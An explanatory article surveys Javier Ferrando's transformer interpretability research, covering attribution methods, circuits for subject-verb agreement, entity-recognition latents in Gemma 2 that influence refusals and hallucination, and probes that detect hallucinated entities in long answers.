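# Javier Ferrando on entity recognition, hallucination and transformer interpretability

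## Ferrando's work on tracing transformer computation, and the 2024 Primer

Javier Ferrando researches interpretability, the study of how trained machine learning models turn their inputs into outputs. He works on transformers, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. At the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025, he and three colleagues described signals inside a language model that mark whether it recognises the person, film, city or song named in a question. The finding is relevant to hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or unsupported, because an answer about a name the model does not recognise has to be made up.

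As of September 2025, Ferrando described himself on his website as a research engineer at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and a final-year doctoral student at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC). He had interned at Meta, Apple and Amazon. He had also been a scholar in MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors, under Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind. He said he was especially interested in making language models safer. By January 2026 he had moved to Amazon. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (Masip, van de Ven and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-wrote, lists that affiliation and states that the work is unrelated to his job there. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists papers by him back to 2020, when he worked on classifying scanned documents. He then worked on machine translation, and on large language models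 from 2023.

### The parts of a transformer

In May 2024 Ferrando published a technical survey of his field, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with Gabriele Sarti and Arianna Bisazza of the University of Groningen and Marta Costa-jussà of Meta. The survey focuses on models that generate text from left to right, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

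Such a model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. The running vector for each token is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, in two steps:

x_mid = x_in + attention output

x_out = x_mid + feed-forward output

Attention is the only step that moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head gives a weight to the current token and to every earlier one. The head applies a fixed linear transformation to their vectors and adds the weighted sum to the current token's stream. The feed-forward layer, which has thousands of neurons, then processes each token separately. Each neuron computes how well the incoming vector matches its input weights and adds its output weights to the stream in proportion to the result. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the last token's vector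 into a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.

Each component adds its output to the stream, so the final vector is a sum of contributions from identifiable components. Researchers can multiply one component's contribution by the final matrix to see which next tokens it directly promotes. This calculation misses the component's indirect effects through later layers.

### Locating a behaviour and decoding a vector

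Ferrando and colleagues sort the field's methods by purpose. Some find the parts of the input or network responsible for a behaviour, and others decode the information in a vector. The survey ends with a catalogue of mechanisms that researchers had found by combining both kinds of method.

Input attribution scores each input token by how much it influences the model's prediction. One common method computes the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the token's vector. Another deletes the token and reruns the model.

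Activation patching finds which components of a network contribute to a behaviour. The researcher writes two prompts that differ in one respect, for instance a sentence whose subject is "executive" and the same sentence with "executives". The researcher runs the model on both and stores its internal values from the singular prompt, then runs the plural prompt again with one component's value replaced by the stored one. If the prediction moves from "have" towards "has", that component carries information about the difference. Repeating this for every component shows which ones matter, and together these make up a circuit. Because patching intervenes on the model, it supports a causal claim, but only about the contrast between the two prompts.

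The simplest decoding method is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as grammatical number, from the model's vectors. If a probe succeeds, the vectors contain that information, but the model may not use it.

A probe also needs the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) reduce that dependence. They start from the assumption that a model represents many more concepts than its vectors have dimensions, by giving each concept a direction and letting the directions overlap. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each vector z as a sum of a few of them:

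f = ReLU(W_enc z + b_enc)

ẑ = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent, and the matching column of W_dec is that latent's direction, so ẑ is a constant plus each direction multiplied by its activation. Training minimises

‖z − ẑ‖₂² + α‖f‖₁

where the left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction and the right-hand term penalises having many or strong activations. A larger α gives sparser and less accurate descriptions. Nobody tells the SAE what the latents should mean; researchers work that out afterwards from the texts on which each one fires. The result depends on the training run. Masip and colleagues caution that an SAE trained from a different random start can find different features, and that one concept can split across several latents.

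In steering, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction to the residual stream while the model runs and observes how the output changes. Unlike a probe, this can show that changing a signal changes the model's behaviour. It doesn't show whether the model relies on the signal when nobody intervenes, especially if the added amount takes the signal outside the range it has on ordinary inputs.

### How a model recalls a fact

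The Primer describes a circuit for factual recall, much of which Mor Geva and colleagues worked out in 2023 on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, models far smaller than today's. In the prompt "The Colosseum stands in the city of", the name covers several tokens. Information only travels from left to right, so the name's last token is the first place where the whole name can be combined. In the early layers, attention heads bring the pieces of the name to that token. Feed-forward layers then add attributes of the entity to the token's residual stream, such as that it is an amphitheatre, that it is ancient, and that it is in Rome, whether or not the prompt calls for them.

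Meanwhile, information about the kind of attribute wanted, here a city, moves from the words after the name to the last token of the prompt. Attention heads in later layers then attend from that token to the end of the name and copy the matching attribute to the last token. "Rome" then gets the highest logit.

The account doesn't explain what happens when the model has no attributes to gather. The model must still predict a token at the end of the prompt, and the circuit as described has no step that checks whether the early layers retrieved any attributes. Ferrando's entity-recognition latents, which fire at the last token of a name, are a candidate for that step.

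### ALTI: dividing up a sum

Ferrando's own tracing methods predate the Primer and are a form of input attribution. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) proposed ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) as a replacement for attention weights, which researchers had for years taken to show which words matter. Attention weights don't measure the size or direction of the vector that a head copies, and they leave out the residual stream, which carries a token's own vector forward whatever the heads do.

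ALTI builds on an algebraic result by Goro Kobayashi and colleagues. Once the attention weights for a given sentence are known, the output of the attention block at each token is a sum of vectors, one for every input token, plus a constant. Kobayashi's group scored each of those vectors by its length. Ferrando and colleagues objected that length ignores direction, and that the usual formula for length squares every number, so that the few dimensions with abnormally large values in these models dominate the score. They measured instead how close each part z comes to the total y, using the sum of absolute values, written ‖·‖₁:

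closeness(z) = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − z‖₁)

share(z) = closeness(z) ÷ the closeness of all parts added together

Suppose the total is y = (4, 2), the sum of (3, 2) and (1, 0). The size of y is 4 + 2 = 6. The part (3, 2) is at distance 1 + 0 = 1 from the total, so its closeness is 6 − 1 = 5. The part (1, 0) is at distance 3 + 2 = 5, so its closeness is 6 − 5 = 1. Dividing each closeness by their sum gives shares of 5/6 and 1/6.

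The same total could come from (6, 2) and (−2, 0). The second vector is at distance 8 from y, which is more than the size of y, so its closeness is zero and (6, 2) receives the whole share. A score based on length would give (−2, 0) about 24%. Zero seems right for a part that points against the total, but removing that part would change the total from (4, 2) to (6, 2), so a share of zero does not mean that a part has no effect.

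The shares for all pairs of tokens in a layer form a matrix. Multiplying the matrices of successive layers gives each input token's share in the final representation, summed over every path through the network. An earlier method, attention rollout, multiplied raw attention weights in the same way, on the assumption that attention and the residual stream contribute equally at every layer.

Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI by deleting the words it ranked highest and measuring how far the model's confidence in its prediction fell. They also kept only those words and measured how much confidence remained. Across three BERT-type models and four datasets, ALTI did better than gradient methods on both tests. The margin was small on single sentences but wide on long film and restaurant reviews. Both tests are a rough guide, because they give the model incomplete sentences unlike those it was trained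 on. ALTI also leaves out the feed-forward layer. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) criticized attention-based scores mainly for that omission and proposed Value Zeroing, a score that covers the whole block.

### Information Flow Routes

During his internship at Meta, Ferrando applied the same formula to models that generate text and extended the analysis to feed-forward layers. *Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) treats the computation as a graph. The nodes are the states of each token's residual stream, and the edges are the vectors that attention and feed-forward layers add, together with the part that passes through unchanged. The procedure starts at the final state, from which the model predicts the next token, and computes each incoming edge's share of that state. It keeps the edges above a threshold and repeats the process at the nodes they come from.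 The remaining edges form the route by which information reached that prediction.

A single forward pass is enough because the model computes all of these vectors while making its prediction, and the remaining steps are arithmetic on the stored vectors. Patching measures the effect of changing a component's value, so each component tested needs its own run. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, has 144 attention heads, so testing the heads alone takes 144 runs for one pair of prompts. Ferrando and Voita extracted their routes for a batch of 50 examples in 5 seconds, while the developers of ACDC, an automated patching method, had reported 8 minutes for the same task.

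That task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The routes included most of the heads that earlier researchers had found by patching, along with several that were active on nearly every input. These generic heads no longer appeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the scores for a contrasting prompt with three different names. Patching never shows them because it cancels whatever the two prompts have in common.

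Ferrando and Voita also examined how the choice of contrast affects patching results. Earlier researchers had studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a larger number, using a start year ending in 01 as their neutral case. Ferrando and Voita found that the same heads were important in that neutral case, which makes sense because the model still has to avoid 00. With a start year ending in 00, the heads became less important. They concluded that patching is fragile because its result depends on a template that a person picked. The example does show that a poor contrast can hide the mechanism under study.

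Attribution measures how much each component contributes to a sum, but not what would happen if that component changed. A head may supply much of a vector in a direction that no later component uses. The method also takes the attention weights as given, so a word that affects the output by redirecting attention gets no credit for that effect. And when researchers disable one component, later ones sometimes compensate, which nobody could predict from the undisturbed run.

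Because their method needs no paired prompts, Ferrando and Voita could run Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences of ordinary web text and look for the heads that matter in general. Heads that draw on the previous token ranked among the most important in their layers, as did heads that join the pieces of a split word. Some heads that hardly mattered on web text were among the most important for addition. Most layers added almost nothing to the vector of the first full stop in a text, and it functioned for later tokens much like the marker that opens a text. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual models by other researchers, used the method alongside a form of patching and noted that it tends to return larger circuits with more generic components.

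These results come from models that are now several generations old. In March 2025 Anthropic published a circuit-tracing method that also uses attribution to build a graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are sparse features instead of whole token vectors, and the method then tests parts of the graph by intervening on them. Anthropic's researchers applied the method to Claude and found, among other things, features for known entities.

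### A direction shared by English and Spanish

Ferrando's October 2024 study of subject-verb agreement combines locating, decoding and steering in one experiment. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) asked whether Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, uses the same internal mechanism in English and Spanish to match a verb to its subject. Their English sentences put a relative clause between the subject and the verb, so the model has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural over several words.

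Patching identified head 7 in layer 13 as the most important attention head. In the feed-forward layer that follows it, a single neuron, number 2069, accounted for most of the effect. The neuron raises the logits of plural verbs such as "are" and "were" when its activation is positive, and those of singular verbs such as "is" and "has" when it is negative. As this predicts, the head's output aligned positively with the neuron's input weights for plural subjects and negatively for singular ones. The direction along which the head's outputs varied most was almost enough by itself to separate singular from plural. The analysis identified the same head and neuron in Spanish sentences built on the same pattern.

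The shared location could still be a coincidence, so Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the direction computed from English sentences and added it to the head's output while the model read Spanish. This switched the model's preference from the singular verb to the plural, and subtracting the direction switched it from plural to singular. The model's other top predictions stayed mostly the same, which suggests that the intervention changed little besides grammatical number. However, they chose the size of the intervention for its effect on separate validation examples, so the experiment is stronger evidence of what the direction can do than of how much the model depends on it.

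The result carried over only partly to a newer model, Gemma 2 2B. This model also has one leading head for number, in layer 19, but the English direction fully reversed the Spanish prediction only for plural subjects. For singular subjects, it narrowed the gap. Ferrando and Costa-jussà said the main limits of their work were that it covered only two languages and one family of models.

Two papers from 2026 bear on those limits. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) patched attention heads in five model families, using prompts in 29 languages. The models used similar sets of heads across languages that conjugate their verbs, while the sets for languages that do not conjugate resembled these much less. English fell in between, and was closer to the conjugating languages in the third person singular, the one form where its regular verbs change. Many of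 the shared heads also attended to the same parts of the prompt across languages. The prompts were bare conjugation drills, so there is less evidence about natural sentences. Sharing a set of heads is also a weaker form of similarity than having a direction from one language work in another.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 agreement circuits from five models, using nouns of varying frequency and three separate draws of examples. On average, the circuits kept about 90% or more of the full model's accuracy. But circuits from different draws of equally common nouns differed about as much as circuits from nouns of different frequency. The exact connections in a circuit therefore depend partly on which examples were drawn, which is a reason to use the word "circuit" with caution. Ferrando and Costa-jussà made a coarser claim, about one head and one direction, and supported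 it with an intervention.

In the agreement circuit, a head writes a direction and a neuron reads it, and the pairing works only while the two match. In a 2026 paper, Ferrando, Masip and colleagues examine what happens to such pairings when a network learns new tasks and forgets old ones. A feature's direction may rotate to overlap with others, it may fade, or it may keep its strength while later layers lose the ability to read it. Only in the last case can the network recover the feature by adjusting its readers. The researchers trained a small image classifier on five tasks in turn, then rebuilt the readers to fit the altered directions. Accuracy recovered for the first task but barely for the others, which suggests fading, though they call the result preliminary because the experiment was small.

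## Finding and steering entity-recognition signals in Gemma 2

A language model asked about a basketball player it has no information on sometimes declines to answer and sometimes invents a birthplace. The recall circuit described in the Primer explains neither response. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues proposed that an internal signal for whether the model recognises the name is a key part of the explanation. Ferrando and Oscar Obeso of ETH Zürich led the project during the MATS programme, with Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda.

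They studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which have about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Google DeepMind (2024) had already trained more than 400 SAEs for every layer of these two models and released them as Gemma Scope. These SAEs set a latent's activation to zero whenever it falls below a learned threshold, so at any token the latent is either off or clearly on.

### Sorting entities by what the model can answer

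The dataset contains 34,734 entities from Wikidata, a public database: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. Each has a few attributes, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a song's artist, album, year and genre. For each attribute, the researchers gave the model an unfinished sentence like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by" and compared its continuation with the database, allowing for small differences in spelling. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. The researchers discarded entities with exactly one right answer.

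The labels therefore describe what one model can answer, and two models may sort the same film differently. Ferrando and colleagues aimed for a reasonable separation between the groups rather than perfect labels, and they acknowledge that some labels are wrong. A model can guess an attribute of something it doesn't know, or miss the attributes in the database while knowing other things. Discarding the middle group limits the damage from guessing, since one lucky guess only removes an obscure film from the data. But a song whose lyrics the model can recite still counts as unknown if the model gets the artist, album, year and genre wrong.

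### Choosing one latent for four types of entity

The researchers then looked at the residual stream at the last token of each name. For every latent in every layer, they recorded whether it fired, and computed a separation score:

score = share of known entities on which the latent fires − share of unknown entities on which it fires

A latent scores 1 if it fires on every known entity and no unknown ones, and 0 if it fires equally often on both. To find latents for unknown entities, Ferrando and his coauthors reversed the subtraction, taking the rate at which a latent fires on unknown entities minus the rate at which it fires on known ones.

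A latent could get a high score by detecting something narrow, such as famous athletes. Ferrando and colleagues therefore computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and ranked each latent by its lowest score. The invented numbers below, in percentage points, show the effect of this rule.

| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 90 − 5 = 85 | 88 − 8 = 80 | 80 − 5 = 75 | 35 − 20 = 15 | 15 |
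| Latent B | 70 − 10 = 60 | 65 − 10 = 55 | 60 − 10 = 50 | 55 − 10 = 45 | 45 |

Latent A has the higher average, about 64 against 52.5, but the rule selects latent B because latent A is nearly useless for songs. The researchers also excluded any latent that fired on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection, because a signal about names should be inactive on most text. They used half of the entities for this search and kept most of the rest for testing.

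In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then levelled off. The latents that worked for all four types were concentrated in the middle layers, while latents in earlier layers were more specialised. The two top-ranked latents, which the rest of the paper mostly uses, are a known-entity latent in layer 13 and an unknown-entity latent in layer 15. Their position fits the recall circuit because they fall between the early layers that gather attributes and the later heads that copy them.

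The known-entity latent fires on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity latent fires on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested both latents on sentences about companies, landmarks and invented fantasy places, and concluded from the activations that the latents generalise well beyond the four entity types in the dataset.

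### New songs and predictable names

To test names the models were unlikely to have learned, Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 titles of songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff, which they give as August 2024. The unknown-entity latent fired on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model on which they repeated the main experiments. The known-entity latent fired on 6%, 22% and 13%, respectively. The unknown-entity latent fired more often in all three models, as expected, but at least 41% of the titles triggered neither latent in Gemma 2 2B. Some of the misses may have occurred because the titles were not new to the models. New songs often share titles with older ones, and the researchers acknowledge a possible overlap with the training data.

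The researchers also considered a simpler explanation, that the latents respond only to how predictable a word is. Famous names are easier to predict word by word (after "12 Angry", "Men" is a likely next word), so such latents would separate known from unknown names fairly well. On ordinary web text, the researchers measured the correlation between each latent's activation and the probability the model had given to the token it fired on. In Gemma 2 2B the correlation was 0.067 for the known-entity latent and 0.000 for the unknown-entity latent, and they concluded that predictability alone can't explain the latents.

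For the known-entity latent this is weaker evidence than it looks. It fires on only 0.6% of tokens, so it cannot correlate strongly with anything that varies across all of them. If one treats the latent as simply on or off, the standard formula is

correlation = gap × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of tokens on which it fires, and the gap is the difference in average probability between those tokens and the rest, in standard deviations. With p = 0.006, a correlation of 0.067 corresponds to a gap of almost 0.9 standard deviations, which is large. The zero for the unknown-entity latent is more reassuring. A comparison of known and unknown names that are equally predictable would be a better test for both.

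### Steering the chat model

To test whether changing the recognition latents changes the model's behaviour, the researchers switched from the base model, which only continues text, to the chat version. Google had trained the chat version partly on examples that encourage it to decline to answer, in order to reduce hallucinations. The researchers turned their sentences into questions, such as "Who directed the movie 12 Angry Men?", and counted a reply as a knowledge refusal if it contained a stock phrase about lacking information.

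With x for the residual stream and d for a latent's direction, the steering step is

x_new = x + αd

They applied it at the last token of the name and at the tokens that mark the end of the user's message. Using separate validation questions, they set the strength α between 400 and 550, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector. If d is at right angles to x, then x + αd is more than twice as long as x and points about 63 degrees away from it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) later found that steering of this strength pushes the unknown-entity latent beyond its natural range.

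The test set was a sample of 100 questions about unknown entities. To check whether any large change to its activations would make the model decline, the researchers repeated the procedure with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. The unmodified Gemma 2 2B declined some questions about each of the four entity types, and it declined almost all of them when the unknown-entity latent was added. The same intervention also affected a question about a famous person. When asked where LeBron James was born, the model normally answered Akron, Ohio, but with steering it replied that it could not provide personal details like birthplaces.

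The known-entity latent had a much smaller effect, reducing the refusal rate only slightly. The paper's best-known example uses this latent. Asked when the nonexistent player Wilson Brown was born, the unmodified model declined to answer for lack of information. With the latent added, it described him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994. Steering with this latent can therefore produce a hallucination, but the refusal rates suggest that it usually doesn't.

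A series of answers in the appendix illustrates how steering breaks down at high strengths. The question was about the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to Gemma 2 2B. Without steering, the model invented an answer, Berlin. With α at 200, 300 and 400, it declined to answer. At 500, which is within the range the researchers used, it replied that Barnhorst was a professional soccer player. From 700 upwards, the replies contained stray characters, and several changed his name to Barnhart. One question isn't enough to show how common such failures are, but the effect clearly does not grow steadily with α.

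### Removing the direction from the weights

Taking a direction away comes closer than steering to testing whether the model relies on it. Ferrando and colleagues edited every matrix that writes to the residual stream, using a method that Andy Arditi, Obeso and others had developed for refusals of harmful requests. For a direction d of length 1, written as a row vector, the edit is

W_new = W − W dᵀ d

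This subtracts from each row of W the part that lies along d, so no component can write in that direction. Removing the unknown-entity direction this way sharply reduced refusals in Gemma 2 2B. The questions were about entities for which the model had got every attribute wrong, so many of the extra answers were probably made up.

This is the paper's best evidence that the model relies on the direction, because the edit does not push anything to an extreme value. However, the edit is not specific to entity recognition. It acts at every layer and every token, including the tokens of the reply, whereas the latent acts as a recognition signal at the end of a name. Directions in a transformer also overlap, so removing one removes part of others. The experiment supports the conclusion that something along this direction matters for refusals, but it does not establish whether that is the latent's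 activity on the name.

Results were weaker in the other models. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern with smaller effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the unknown-entity latent raised refusals and removing its direction lowered them. Adding the known-entity latent did not lower refusals, even though the unmodified Llama declined many questions about unknown entities. The evidence that steering can cause hallucinations therefore comes mainly from Gemma, where the change was small.

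### Less attention to unfamiliar names

To explain how the latents might act, Ferrando and colleagues examined the circuit for recalling facts. They patched internal values from a prompt about a known entity, such as "LeBron James joined the", into the same prompt about an unknown one, such as "Wilson Brown joined the", and measured how far the model's prediction shifted towards the known player's team. The circuit resembled the one earlier researchers had described in other models.

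In Gemma 2 2B, two of the heads that copy attributes to the end of the prompt, L18H5 (layer 18, head 5) and L20H3, mattered for all four entity types. For Kawhi Leonard, L18H5 promotes tokens such as "Clippers" and "Raptors", and L20H3 promotes "NBA" and "basketball". For the song "Boombastic", both promote "reggae" and "Jamaican". Both heads attend more to the name when the entity is known.

A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from each earlier token, and it attends most to the tokens whose keys match the query. The researchers suspected that the recognition latents change the key at the end of the name. If so, changing the latents there should change how much attention the name receives. They added the unknown-entity latent to prompts about known entities and the known-entity latent to prompts about unknown ones. They then compared the results with those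 of ten random latents over 100 prompts. The table gives the number of these ten comparisons in which the expected change was statistically significant.

| Model | Known-entity latent raises attention | Unknown-entity latent lowers attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 10 |

The exception is the top unknown-entity latent in Gemma 2 9B. The second-ranked latent succeeded in 9 of 10 comparisons, although trying a runner-up after the first choice fails makes a positive result easier to get. But these tests used a steering strength of only 100 in the Gemma models and 20 in Llama, so they are less open to the objection that very strong steering can make a model do almost anything.

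The proposed mechanism plausibly explains why the model fails to recall facts, since fewer attributes reach the end of the prompt if the heads attend less to a name. It explains less about why the model declines to answer. A model with no attributes to report could still guess a common birthplace, as Gemma did with Leo Barnhorst, so something else must turn missing information into a refusal. The attention experiments used unfinished sentences and the refusal experiments used questions. The paper doesn't test whether the two are connected, for example by restoring the attention and checking whether the refusals disappear. Ferrando and colleagues call this part of their work an initial exploration.

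### Asking the model whether it knows

They also tested whether the latents affect a model's answers about its own knowledge. They used the prompt "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", changing the type and name for each entity, and measured the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No". Adding the unknown-entity latent to prompts about known entities reduced this difference, and adding the known-entity latent to prompts about unknown entities increased it. The researchers describe the effect as slight and found a similar pattern in Gemma 2 9B.

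Without steering, Gemma 2 2B leaned towards "Yes" even for unknown entities. A latent in its middle layers separates known from unknown names, but the model makes poor use of that information when asked about those names directly. The presence of a signal inside a model is therefore a poor guide to whether the model's statements reflect it.

### What chat training adds

DeepMind trained the layer-by-layer Gemma Scope SAEs for the 2B model on the base version, using ordinary text. Ferrando and colleagues also selected their latents by running the base version on unfinished sentences. The latents' directions nevertheless changed how often the chat version declined to answer. From this, Ferrando and colleagues argue that the base model already had a detector for unfamiliar names, presumably because it helps to predict text, and that chat training connected this detector to declining rather than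 building a new one.

The researchers cite other studies that support the argument, in which further training mostly adjusted existing mechanisms. It is also plausible because linking an existing signal to a new behaviour should take less training than learning the signal afresh. But the steering result alone does not establish the argument. Chat training changes a model's weights only moderately, so a direction from the base model will probably keep much of its meaning in the chat version even if chat training did not use it. A strong push along that direction could make a name look unfamiliar to the model, which could then decline to answer through another mechanism that chat training created.

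The removal experiment is stronger evidence, because the chat model refused less often when it could no longer write in the direction. Direct evidence would come from comparing the base and chat models to find components that read the signal only in the chat model. The paper does not include this comparison, and it appropriately claims only that the results suggest chat training repurposed an existing mechanism.

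### Whether this is self-knowledge

The researchers' most ambitious claim is that models may have self-knowledge, by which they mean "internal representations about their own capabilities". In the first preprint, from November 2024, Ferrando and colleagues wrote that the latents suggest that models "can have" it. The abstract of *Do I Know This Entity?* on the conference website is stronger, with "shows" in place of "suggests". In the revised preprint of February 2025 and the published conference paper, they wrote that models "might have" self-knowledge. They also added the caveat about labelling errors, the song test and the Llama experiments to the main text in the revision, and replaced "self-knowledge" with "knowledge awareness" in several places.

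The dataset favours the claim because its labels depend on whether the model could answer, so a latent that predicts them carries information about what the model can do. But a latent that only tracked how often a name occurred in the training data would also predict the labels well, since models know most about the things people write about most. Such a latent would represent a fact about the name that merely correlates with the model's abilities. The reaction to "Michael Joordan" points towards this second reading, because the extra letter makes the name unfamiliar but still easy to connect with the person probably meant. Separating the two readings would require names that are common in the training data but about which the model can recall little, and rare names about which it can recall a lot.

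The researchers note that this kind of awareness does not imply other forms of self-knowledge and may be specific to recalling facts, so the result gives no reason to think that a model can assess its skill at arithmetic or its own motives. Even within factual recall, recognising a name is different from being right about it, since a model may know a player's team but not his birth date. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) draws the same distinction for a family of Polish models. Ferrando and colleagues searched for a separate latent, at the end of the question, that tracks uncertainty and could signal that a particular answer will be wrong.

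## Detecting hallucinations from a model's internal activations

An internal signal can help predict a model's errors even if the model doesn't use it. In the last experiment of *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in Gemma 2B IT, a chat model from the generation before Gemma 2. They asked it about films, cities and songs, but left out basketball players because the model declined almost all questions about them. After discarding the remaining refusals, they searched for latents whose activation just before the answer differed between right and wrong answers.

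Recognising a name doesn't guarantee a right answer, so the researchers read the latents at the end of the prompt, where information about the whole question can collect. They also compared average activations instead of the firing rates used for the separation scores, since uncertainty may come in degrees.

The best latent separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random wrong answer above a random right one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. For example, if a detector gives 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to three wrong answers and 0.7, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 to four right ones, the wrong answer scores higher in 9 of the 12 possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 9/12 = 0.75.

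Anyone who uses the detector must also choose a threshold. At 0.5, it flags two of the three wrong answers and one of the four right ones, so its recall is 67% at a 25% false-positive rate.

The latent's F1 score, which combines recall with the share of warnings that are correct, was 72 out of 100. That is modest, because flagging every answer would score 67 if half were wrong. On web text, the latent fired on sentences about undisclosed or unknown facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. It seems to represent missing information in general, and the model may or may not apply that concept to its own memory.

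### Labelling the entities in long answers

A single warning before a long answer is of little use when the answer mixes true and false statements. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to score every token as the model writes it. Obeso led the project, and Ferrando is the third author. According to the paper, Ferrando contributed early experiments on the labelling method, worked on the final dataset and some of the baselines, and took an active part in the writing.

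The researchers chose to label entities, such as names, dates and citations, because these occupy specific tokens, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence. To get answers full of entities, they used LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 prompts, and wrote about ten times as many new ones. The new set, LongFact++, covers specialised topics, famous people, research citations and landmark US court cases.

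Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, unsupported or unverifiable. A real name or date still counted as unsupported if it was wrong in its sentence. The researchers also treated unverifiable entities as hallucinations, so a probe could do well partly by detecting how obscure a statement is.

To check the labels, a person independently verified 50 entities and agreed with Claude on 84%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%. The researchers also planted 904 errors in 100 rephrased Wikipedia passages. Claude found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Labeling mistakes like these affect the test data as well as the training data, so even a perfect detector would probably score below 1.

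### Training the probes

The simpler of the two detectors is a linear probe that reads the residual stream about 95% of the way through the model's layers. For a token with vector h, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training changes only w and b, and the model's own output stays the same.

The labels cover whole entities, but the error may sit in one token. If a model gives the wrong year in "born in 2002", the words "born in" are harmless, and a probe trained to flag them would learn the wrong lesson. The training loss therefore has two parts:

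loss = (1 − ω) × error on each token + ω × error on the highest score in each entity

The second part rewards the probe if at least one token in a false entity scores high, and requires every token in a true entity to score low. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the probe first learns from all tokens and later concentrates on the most informative ones.

The other detector adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices, to the layers before the probe. The adapters improve detection but change the probe's input vectors. Training may therefore create part of the signal, so the linear probe without adapters is better evidence of what the original model represents.

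The adapters can also make the model's answers less accurate. In Llama-3.1-8B, unrestricted adapters lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. When the researchers penalised changes to the model's next-token predictions, accuracy was 71.2% and the AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

### Comparison with semantic entropy

The main rival method, semantic entropy, samples several answers to the same question and groups those with the same meaning. With p(c) as the share of answers in group c, it computes

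H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

H is 0 if all ten samples give the same city, and 0.69 if they split evenly between two cities. The method assumes that a model making up an answer will often make up a different one each time. In the long answers, Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before each entity and sampled ten continuations. This sampling takes a lot of computation, and the method misses any error that the model repeats consistently.

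The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B. HealthBench consists of medical prompts, TriviaQA of short factual questions and MATH of mathematics problems. The last column gives the share of hallucinations (or wrong answers) that the LoRA probe finds at a 10% false-positive rate.

| Test set | Semantic entropy, AUROC | Linear probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, AUROC | LoRA probe, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
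| LongFact | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| HealthBench | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| MATH | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The probes' advantage on long answers is large, but the comparison somewhat favours them. They were trained on labels from the same process that produced the test labels, so they could learn Claude's labelling habits as well as the facts, while semantic entropy requires no training. A sentence can also continue in many true ways, which raises its entropy even when the model isn't uncertain about a fact.

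The result on MATH is the most surprising, since the researchers trained the probes on entities, not reasoning. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, however, semantic entropy did as well on MATH as the linear probe, at about 0.85. The researchers scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, which gives long solutions more chances of a high score. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so length may explain part of the result.

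Training on short answers would be much cheaper, but probes trained only on TriviaQA scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on such answers, however many examples they had. When probes trained on long answers were tested on short ones, the gap was below 0.05.

Asking the model whether a sentence quoted from its long answer contained a hallucination was even less effective, with an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.68. Training the models on this question barely helped. As with the recognition latents, a probe can read information from the model's vectors that mostly doesn't show up in the model's answers about itself.

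### What the warnings miss and what they cost

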